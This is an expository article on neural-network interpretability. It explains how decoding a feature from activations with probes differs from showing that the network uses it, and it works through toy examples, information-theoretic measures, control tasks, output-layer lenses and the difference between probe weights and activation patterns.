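# Features a neural network uses and features an analyst can decode from it

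## What activations are, and three questions to ask of them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The intermediate results are lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, try to find out how these numbers relate to properties that people care about. They can often read a property from the numbers, such as whether a statement is true, what year a named person was born, or how many objects a picture shows. This does not establish that the network uses the property, because information can be present in its internal activity without affecting its output, just as the warmth of a car's bonnet shows that the engine has been running but does not help turn the wheels.

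### Layers, activations and directions

Most networks consist of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (a common one replaces negative sums with zero), and passes the resulting list on. Each position in the list is a unit. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is the list that one layer produces for one input, so it changes with the input. Layers that come later in the computation are called downstream layers. They depend on the input only through the activations that reach them.

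The language models behind chatbots are transformers, networks that split text into short pieces called tokens and keep a list of numbers for each token. In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, each list has 4,096 numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the transformer's central channel, the residual stream, as a running total. Each layer computes something from the current lists and adds the result to them, so the list at any depth equals the token's original encoding plus everything the layers have added so far. Because layers add to the total rather than overwriting it, what one layer contributes tends to stay there, whether or not any later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues call such material "leftover" information.

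A list of $d$ numbers also specifies a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. A direction is a line through this activation space. An activation's coordinate along a direction is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers: for an activation $h = (h_1, \dots, h_d)$ and a direction $w = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$, it is

$$w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d.$$

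A direction can consist of a single unit, with weight 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest, or it can mix thousands of units. Analysts search over mixtures because training doesn't force a network to represent each property in a single unit.

### Reading an activation and changing one

To read a property, an analyst runs the network on many inputs for which the property is known, records the activations at one layer, and fits a probe to them. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that predicts the property from the activation. A linear probe for birth year in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 weights and a constant, fitted to bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the right year. A property is decodable from a layer if a specified probe predicts it well from that layer's activations. The probe uses only a copy of the activations, so it doesn't affect the network's run.

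An intervention alters the run. The analyst stops the computation at some layer, changes the activation, and lets the later layers compute from the changed version. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a single direction $w$ for both probing and steering. To probe, they compute a score, $w \cdot h$, from the activation $h$. To steer, they replace $h$ with $h + a\|h\|w$, where $\|h\|$ is the activation's distance from zero and $a$ sets the strength of the steering, and then measure how the model's behaviour shifts. Analysts can also delete a direction from an activation, or replace part of an activation with its value on a different input, which is called an interchange intervention.

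### A network with an idle unit

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, wrote down a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers between 0 and 9, called $i$, $j$ and $k$, and outputs their sum. Between input and output lies one layer of three units, with no nonlinear function, so each unit simply holds a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights from the inputs are (1, 1, 0) for unit 1, (1, 1, 1) for unit 2 and (0, 0, 1) for unit 3. The activation is therefore

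$$(i+j,\;\; i+j+k,\;\; k).$$

The output weights on the three units are 0, 1 and 0:

$$\text{output} = 0\cdot(i+j) + 1\cdot(i+j+k) + 0\cdot k = i+j+k.$$

Someone who knew only that the network adds three numbers might guess that it adds the first two and then the third, as many people do. If so, some part of the network should hold $i+j$. Unit 1 holds exactly $i+j$ on all thousand possible inputs, so a probe with weight 1 on that unit and 0 elsewhere decodes $i+j$ without error.

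The guess also predicts the result of an interchange. Take the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), which sum to 6 and 15. If the network adds a stored $i+j$ to $k$, and we replace the stored value in the run on (1, 2, 3) with the one from the run on (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Input (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
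| Input (1, 2, 3), unit 1 set to 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Input (1, 2, 3), unit 2 set to 15 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 15 |

Swapping unit 1 leaves the output at 6, as would setting it to any other value, because its output weight is zero. Unit 3 has no effect on the output either, though $k$ can be decoded perfectly from it too. Only unit 2 affects the output, and swapping it gives 15, not 12, because unit 2 holds the total.

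Geiger and colleagues picked these weights by hand, and their example proves that an analyst can decode a feature the network doesn't use. This also happens in trained networks. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted a probe for birth year in Llama-2-7B with no penalty on large weights. The probe decoded the year, but replacing one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with another person's brought the model's predicted decade no closer to the second person's than leaving the coordinate unchanged.

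### Three questions

The example suggests three questions to ask about any property and any activation:

- Can the property be decoded from the activation?
- Does the network use it?
- Is it a component of the network's own computation, or only of an analyst's description of that computation?

Information is decodable only relative to a specified probe. A network uses information if altering that information through an intervention changes what the network goes on to do in the way the information's content predicts. The change must match the prediction because a large enough disturbance to almost any activation will change the output somehow, whereas $i+j$ predicts 12 specifically.

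Unit 1 shows that a property can be decodable but unused. The reverse also happens, at least for linear probes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies a vision model that counts objects and processes an image as a set of patches. In the middle layers, the activations at patches containing objects influenced the model's answer, but a linear probe could recover the count from them only poorly. In the final layers, the probe recovered the count accurately from such patches, but their activations no longer influenced the answer. A plausible explanation is that a patch in an earlier layer carries information about its own object, which contributes to the total count but doesn't reveal it.

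It is harder to see how a network could use a property that is still not a component of its own computation, but the three-unit network contains an example, which Geiger and colleagues did not need for their argument. Subtracting unit 3 from unit 2 gives $(i+j+k)-k$, which is $i+j$ again. An analyst can therefore describe each activation by a different set of three numbers: unit 1, the difference between units 2 and 3, and unit 3. This loses no information, since adding the difference to unit 3 gives unit 2. The analyst can then do the interchange on the difference, which is 3 on the input (1, 2, 3) and 9 on the input (4, 5, 6). If the difference is set to 9 during the run on (1, 2, 3) and units 1 and 3 keep their values, unit 2 has to become 9 + 3 = 12. The output is then 12, which matches the prediction from the add-two-then-the-third guess, and the match holds for every pair of inputs.

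By the test of use, then, the network uses $i+j$. But the weights implement a simpler process, in which unit 2 adds all three inputs in one step and the output copies unit 2. The network never adds a stored $i+j$ to a stored $k$ on the way to the output. The analyst divided unit 2 into an $i+j$ part and a $k$ part, and needed the idle unit 3 to do it.

Other divisions work equally well. Subtracting *twice* unit 3 from unit 2 gives $i+j-k$, which is 0 on (1, 2, 3) and 3 on (4, 5, 6). If we replace the 0 with the 3 and hold unit 3 fixed, unit 2 becomes 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. The output is then 9, as expected from an algorithm that computes $i+j-k$ and then adds $2k$. Any multiple of unit 3 would work, so infinitely many algorithms, each with its own intermediate quantity, fit this network under interchange. The answer of 12 for $i+j$ also depends on holding unit 3 fixed. If an analyst instead raised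 the difference between units 2 and 3 from 3 to 9 by moving straight along its own direction, unit 2 would rise by 3, unit 3 would fall by 3, and the output would be 9.

We can't choose among these algorithms by running more interchanges of the same kind, because all the algorithms pass, so we need a further standard. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's own computation is organised around. They suggest that one way to identify the features of the model is to look for the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. By that standard, the total $i+j+k$ is the only component here, and $i+j$ is only part of the description. A more relaxed analyst could answer that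 the $i+j$ description correctly predicts the results of all its own interchanges, and that asking whether it is "really" in the network adds nothing.

The surplus of algorithms also occurs with trained weights, not just hand-picked ones. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small trained network, with two hidden layers of three units, that computes exclusive-or (it outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). Several incompatible algorithms met strict causal criteria in that network, and each fitted in more than one place.

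### What the answers are good for

How many of these questions an analyst needs to answer depends on the task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that help Google detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Barez and colleagues argue that decodability may be enough for detection, provided it holds on the inputs the probe will receive. It may not, since Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

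A model's answers can also change a good deal while a monitor's reading changes little, so the reading can mislead people who use it to predict what the model is about to do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analysed a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Deleting components that ranked high for the probe but not for the model's answer shifted the probe's reading by about 24 per cent and flipped the model's True/False answer on 6 per cent of statements. Deleting components that ranked high for both shifted the reading by only about 5 per cent but flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on the number deleted.

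A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to activations to push the output in one direction. Unlike a monitor, it works only if downstream layers respond to it, so adding any amount to unit 1 would not change the three-unit network's output. In the three language models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered it. Whether a component is the network's own matters most to someone who wants an explanation of the model that also holds in untested cases. However, Chughtai and Bushnaq warn that features that merely fit the activations could mislead a monitor too.

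In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle (1990) raised the corresponding question about physical systems in general, including brains. He asked whether something about the system itself makes it compute, or whether it computes only relative to someone who treats its states as symbols.

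## What it shows when a property can be decoded

A probe's score depends on the activations, but also on the network, the data that trained it, the probe, and the labelled examples an analyst uses to fit and test the probe (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A score of 87.8, to use Belinkov's hypothetical, means little until someone compares it with what a probe could score without the activations, for example by always guessing the most common label.

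A complete claim that a property is decodable specifies a family of probes (all linear ones, say), a dataset and a baseline. It means that some probe in the family predicts the property better than the baseline on fresh examples from the dataset.

The choice of family matters even in the three-unit network, whose first unit holds $i+j$. A lookup table with one entry for each value from 0 to 18 can always determine whether $i+j$ is odd. A linear probe can apply only a single threshold, and odd and even numbers alternate, so the best one is right on only 55 per cent of the thousand inputs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. No probe can decode some other properties, such as which of $i$ and $j$ is larger, because the network produces the same activation for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3).

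### What an unlimited probe finds

It might seem best, then, to allow any probe at all. Information theory shows where that leads. The entropy $H(T)$ of a property $T$ measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about it, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they have seen the activation $R$. The difference is the mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

By the data-processing inequality, applying any function $c$ to data $R$ cannot add information about a property $T$: $I(T;c(R)) \le I(T;R)$. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't hold more information about any property than the input does.

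In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treated probing as estimating the mutual information between a network's representation and a linguistic property $T$. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, equal to the entropy $H(T)$ minus the probe's cross-entropy in predicting $T$. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view analysts should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

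They then proved that if BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, never gives two different sentences the same activations, the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The assumption is mild, since long lists of continuous numbers almost never coincide. Computing the activations can't add information about the sentence's grammar, and it loses none, because someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence. An unlimited probe would therefore succeed on any property that the sentence determines, and its success would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that giving each sentence its own serial number would do just as well by this measure.

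Measurements in Pimentel and colleagues' paper show how a real probe's limits affect its results. For English parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), they estimated 3.61 bits of uncertainty initially, 0.39 bits after a probe was given a word vector that ignores context, and 0.23 bits after a probe was given BERT's activation. In Finnish the order reversed, with 0.19 bits left after the context-free vector and 0.25 after BERT. BERT's activation can't contain less information than the context-free vector, because the activation determines which word it belongs to. The probe, trained on a finite set of examples, could extract the information more easily from the simpler vector. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should define "ease of extraction", which they did not attempt.

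### Usable information

A definition had appeared a few months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, keep the form of mutual information but allow only predictions from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$. Each member $f$ of the family takes an input $x$ and returns probabilities for the possible values of the property $Y$. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise any member can achieve:

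$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over the best prediction the family can make with no input, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error, the quantity amounts to the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

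Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has. For a reader who can't break the code, its usable information is close to zero, and decrypting it increases the usable information. Similarly, the activation determines whether $i+j$ is odd, which is one bit of mutual information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the linear probes that output a probability (logistic regression). The average of $i+j$ is 9 for both odd and even sums, so the best such probe puts no weight on $i+j$ and outputs 50 per cent every time. The usable information is therefore zero. If a further layer computed the answer and stored it in a unit, the usable information for the same family of probes would be one bit.

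Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that the computation creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. This also fairly describes what the layers of a network do.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the quantity "an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". The label fits because usable information depends on both the activation and the reader, and the analyst picks the reader. The analyst can try to pick one that resembles the rest of the network. The units of a simple next layer start from weighted sums, so the layer could pick up in one step anything a linear probe can decode, but it doesn't have to, as the idle unit shows.

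### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

Between 2018 and 2021, language model researchers developed several ways to tell how much of a probe's success comes from the activations. They worried that a probe with enough weights and examples might learn the task on its own, using the activation only to identify the current word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with labels that mean nothing. The procedure has four steps:

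1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random.
2. Relabel the whole dataset so that each word always carries its random tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Grammatical information can't help a probe predict random tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang used activations from the first context-sensitive layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

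| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one is nearly as accurate on nonsense tags. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

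Pimentel and colleagues criticised selectivity, asking why a probe should score lower for memorising words when memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its prompting method reached 74.48 per cent on those tags, making it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. This fits how the control works, because an activation that identifies a word already contains everything needed to look up the word's random tag. Selectivity is therefore best read as a warning about a particular probe on a particular task.

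Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, changed the measure itself. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations and only Alice has the labels. How many bits must she send so that Bob has the labels too? A good probe shortens the message, because it predicts most labels and Alice only has to send corrections, but Bob needs the probe as well. In the version they call online coding, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, she uses it to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. With $K$ possible labels, blocks that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

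$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

A regularity that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short message. On ELMo's first context-sensitive layer, a probe with two hidden layers correctly predicted 97.5 per cent of real tags and 91.9 per cent of random ones. The message took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. A second coding method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470. Both methods show a roughly fivefold difference in effort that is not apparent from the accuracies.

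Researchers also probe untrained networks that have the same design as the trained ones but random weights. Random layers transform the input without erasing its information, and Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal from them. Voita and Titov report that differences in accuracy often don't clearly favour the trained network. A probe's accuracy on an untrained network can't result from the network's training, so only the margin above that baseline is evidence of what training contributed.

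Subtracting a baseline probe's score can understate what a layer adds. A layer might record the part of speech only where the word leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the bare word, and the difference would be negative even though the layer holds exactly the information the word lacks. Hewitt and colleagues solved this with conditional probing. They trained one probe on the baseline vector joined to the activation and another on the baseline vector joined to zeros. The difference between the two probes' scores estimates what the activation adds. For coarse part-of-speech tags in ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information in the first context-sensitive layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent drop came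 from the second layer retaining less of the word's identity.

### Properties the training task did not need

All these controls concern the probe and the activations, and they leave open whether the network needs the property. To study this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), built training sets in which every example had the same value of a property, such as verb tense or whether the subject was singular or plural. A property that never varies can't help a network tell one answer from another. They then probed the trained networks on sentences where the property did vary.

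The probes did about as well on these networks as on networks whose task required the property. This held even when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, so the result doesn't depend on pretrained vectors that already encoded the property.

Networks probably retain information they don't use because training removes it only when doing so improves the output. For example, the words of a sentence show its tense and shape the activations, so an analyst may be able to decode tense even if the network doesn't use it. Decodability is therefore weak evidence of use, even when the probe is simple and has high selectivity. An analyst who finds a property at every layer may have found only that the input contains it.

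### What practice has kept

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues include much of this work in a checklist for probing studies. They ask researchers to report control-task baselines, use the least expressive probe that will do, show the trend across layers instead of only the best layer, repeat the fit with different random seeds and data, and test by intervention whether the network uses what the probe finds. They list description length as an option. The advice to use the strongest available probe has not lasted. Some months after that advice appeared, *Pareto Probing* (2020) argued for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity because either measure alone is easy to game.

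Some studies use control tasks almost unchanged. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, just as Hewitt and Liang did. Other studies change what they randomise in order to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Its probes predict whether an activation, once patched into another run, will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing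 and 1 for a perfect ranking. All 50 probes at the layers it reports on beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their performance.

"Usable information" is now a standard term beyond probing. For example, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the concept to compare the representations of different networks.

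### Reading through the network's own output layer

Instead of training a probe, an analyst can borrow the network's last step. A language model ends by multiplying its final activation by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the likelier the model is to produce that token. The logit lens applies the same matrix early, to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

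$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

The result is a list of the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. This readout has no fitted weights, so it can't learn a task. On the three-unit network it would return the total $i+j+k$ and ignore the idle unit, because the output weights ignore that unit. But middle layers may store information in a format that $W_U$ does not fit, and then the lens shows noise where a probe would show a pattern. The tuned lens corrects this with a linear adjustment for each layer, $W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, trained to make the reading match the model's final output. Barez and colleagues note that this target pulls the reading towards the final output and may hide the steps in between.

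A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes to an activation affect the final layer, averages this effect over many prompts and positions, and uses the average to decode the activation. This brings it closer than the other two lenses to testing whether the network uses what is decoded. But an average over many prompts doesn't establish what the network did on any one of them. Barez and colleagues also report that the readings are informative only in the middle layers, roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

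If reading through the output layer filtered out everything the model doesn't need for its answer, the final logits ought to be clean. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, checked this with three models that take both images and text. They showed each model computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured objects, some blurred or noisy, and asked whether a certain object was present, with a one-word reply. Then they trained probes to recover details of the scene from the residual stream, from the tuned lens's scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, and from the highest final logits. For Qwen3-VL-8B the linear probes gave:

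| Probe reads | Type of image noise | Colour of the object asked about | Its size | Error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, "Yes" and "No" at all layers | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final logits, top 2 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Final logits, one per layer of the model (30 to 40) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |

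The first three columns of results are accuracies, where 1 is perfect, and in the last column lower is better. Probes can decode little about colour or the other objects from the top two logits, which settle a yes-or-no answer. From a few dozen logits, they decode the colour almost as well as from the whole residual stream. Some of the colour signal comes from questions that name the colour, but the probes also recovered attributes that the question didn't mention. A model's output scores can therefore also carry decodable information that its answer doesn't depend on. This matters in practice because some commercial services show users the top 20 logits. With only those, accuracy fell but stayed above chance for many attributes, and as few as 100 queries were enough to train a probe that beat guessing.

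### Asking a language model to describe activations

A second language model can also serve as the reader. In Patchscopes, the analyst inserts an activation into a prompt designed to make the model describe the activation's content. In LatentQA, developers first train the describing model, or verbaliser, on activations paired with questions and answers. The output is conveniently in plain English, but the reader now contains a great deal of knowledge of its own.

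Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such descriptions contain anything about the network that its input text does not reveal. They took six question sets from earlier evaluations, on tasks such as naming a country's currency, and gave a model of the same type the input text and the question, but no activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, this text-only baseline averaged 64 per cent correct, the trained verbaliser 64 and Patchscopes 38. For Ministral-8B, the figures were 68, 61 and 27. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the trained verbaliser on most of the sets. A verbaliser could therefore pass these evaluations by recovering the prompt and answering with facts stored in its own weights.

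To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target network had learned. They invented people with made-up attributes, including favourite foods and home countries, and trained the target network on their biographies. Both verbalisation methods scored zero on all six attributes when answering questions about these people from the target's activations. In another version, they kept real-world attributes but shuffled them among the people, and the verbaliser's answers matched the original pairings better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The verbaliser still scored zero on the invented people after training on biographies from the invented world. A linear probe on the same activations averaged 25 per cent, where chance was 10 per cent.

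The evidence comes from two fairly small models and only from question-answering. Barez and colleagues mention later verbalisers with more varied training, but report that shortcuts such as reconstructing the input remain severe and common. For now, a fluent description of an activation needs to be compared with a baseline, just as a probe's score does. A text-only baseline, which has the input but no activations, serves the same purpose here as predicting a part of speech from the word alone. A description is evidence about the network only where it is more accurate than that baseline.

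### When a probe fails

The invented biographies also show that a failed readout does not establish that information is absent. A simple linear probe found information about these people in the activations, although the verbalisers had found none. Belinkov quotes two early probing papers that took a classifier's failure to mean that the representation did not encode the property, though one added that it might be encoded in a form that was not useful. Barez and colleagues now list this inference among the improper uses of probing.

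A linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because a linear boundary may not separate the classes, as with odd and even sums. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, tested for this in trained language models. They grouped activations so that each group held one part of speech and no groups with different labels overlapped. If a linear probe can separate the 17 tags perfectly, 17 groups should be enough, and they were for four of the five models. RoBERTa-large needed 1,487, but the practical effect was small, since a linear classifier still fitted 99.97 per cent of its training examples. Random variation in training had a larger effect. On a task about the meanings of prepositions, runs of the same classifier differed in accuracy by as much as 8 per cent.

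A failure to decode a property can still establish something if the claim is limited to the family of probes tested. Xu and colleagues proved that, for families of limited complexity, usable information can be estimated closely from a sample, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. With enough data, then, an analyst can show that *no* linear probe would do much better. That rules out a linear monitor for the property at that layer, but the network may still use the property, because its remaining layers can compute functions that no linear probe can. For example, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* describes an object-counting vision model in which a linear probe recovered the count poorly from the activations that influenced the model's answer.

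## Why the best decoding direction may differ from the one the network uses

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, so analysts often use a successful probe first to read a property and then to change it by pushing activations along that direction. Changing the property this way assumes that the best direction for reading it is also the direction in which activations move when it changes. This assumption can fail even with only two units.

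### A perfect probe with weight on pure noise

Suppose one unit holds a signal plus noise, and a second unit holds the same noise alone:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The signal $s$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the noise $d$ is an unrelated quantity, such as sentence length. The probe $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights are (1, −1), so it relies on both units equally, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about $s$.

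Suppose a later unit reads only $x_1$. For a true statement with $d = 4$, the activation is (5, 4). If the statement were false, the activation would be (3, 4), so the later unit would receive 3 instead of 5. An analyst who moves the activation along the probe's direction until the probe reads −1 arrives at (4, 5). The probe now classifies the statement as false, but the later unit's input has fallen only from 5 to 4, half as much as it would for a false statement. The rest of the edit changed $x_2$, which the later unit does not read.

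The mismatch grows as the second unit's activation gets smaller. If $x_2 = d/10$, the probe that decodes $s$ perfectly is $x_1 - 10x_2$. Moving the activations along its direction, (1, −10), until the probe's output falls from 1 to −1 lowers $x_1$ by only about 0.02, whereas the same change in $s$ itself would lower $x_1$ by 2. The intervention therefore has almost no effect on the later unit.

### Weights and activation patterns

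The first version of this example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Neuroscientists record brain activity through many channels and train a linear decoder on the recordings. They may then assume that the channels with large weights are involved in a mental process. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

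They distinguish a decoder's weights $w$ from its activation pattern $a$, which records how strongly each channel varies with the decoder's output $\hat s = w \cdot x$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of channels varies together, then

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)}.$$

In the first two-unit example, let the signal have variance 1 and the noise, independent of it, variance $v$. Then

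$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+v & v \\ v & v \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern's $x_2$ entry is zero. The pattern is the direction in which the activation moves when $s$ changes and $d$ stays the same. The weights differ from it because they must both respond to the signal and cancel the noise. The two vectors point the same way if all channels vary equally and independently, but Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real recordings are rarely uncorrelated.

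In one simulation, 64 channels mixed a signal with a stronger distractor and random noise. Across 100 simulated datasets, a decoder's weights correlated with the signal's true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty on large weights, and at 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on the type of penalty. Patterns computed from the same decoders correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same difference in image classifiers. They added known changes to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each image's activations with and without the change. For two groups, the patterns reduce to the difference between the groups' average activations. The classifier weights separated the two groups better than the patterns did, but the patterns aligned better with the actual shift in activations, in all 13 convolutional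 layers of one network and on all three datasets.

Patterns are also more stable than weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports training each probe five times on overlapping parts of the data and compares the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Between the two least similar versions of a probe, the median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns.

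An activation pattern describes how activations vary with a property, which does not establish that the network uses what the pattern describes. The three-unit network from the first section holds $i+j$ in an idle unit and the total $i+j+k$ in the unit that determines the output. A probe with all its weight on the idle unit decodes $i+j$ perfectly, but pushing the activations along its direction does not change the output. The probe's activation pattern is proportional to (1, 1, 0), because the idle unit and the total both rise when $i+j$ rises. On the input (1, 2, 3), adding 6 times this pattern to the activations raises the output from 6 to 12, which is correct for a new $i+j$ of 9. But half of the pattern is on the idle unit, and the pattern would be the same if the output ignored the total as well. Patterns also include anything else that happens to vary with the property in the analyst's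 data.

### Why quiet directions get large weights

In the two-unit example, putting weight on the noise helped the probe. Emneby and colleagues show that probes also put large weights on directions that contribute nothing, simply because activations vary little along them. Their argument covers probes that predict a number, such as a birth year.

They describe each activation by its coordinates along its principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. This splits the fitting of the probe into a separate problem for each direction. For one direction, let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$, $f_j$ the value to predict (both measured from their averages), and $n$ the number of examples. The fit chooses the weight $w$ that minimises the squared error plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$:

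$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, so $\sum_j z_j(wz_j - f_j) + \lambda w = 0$. Dividing by $n$ turns the sum of $z_j^2$ into the variance along the direction and the sum of $z_j f_j$ into the covariance with the target. Solving for the weight then gives

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

Without a penalty, the weight on a direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. Even if the direction is unrelated to the target, the two covary by chance in a sample of size $n$, typically by about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the coordinate along the direction and of the target. The weight is then about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_v$ shrinks toward zero.

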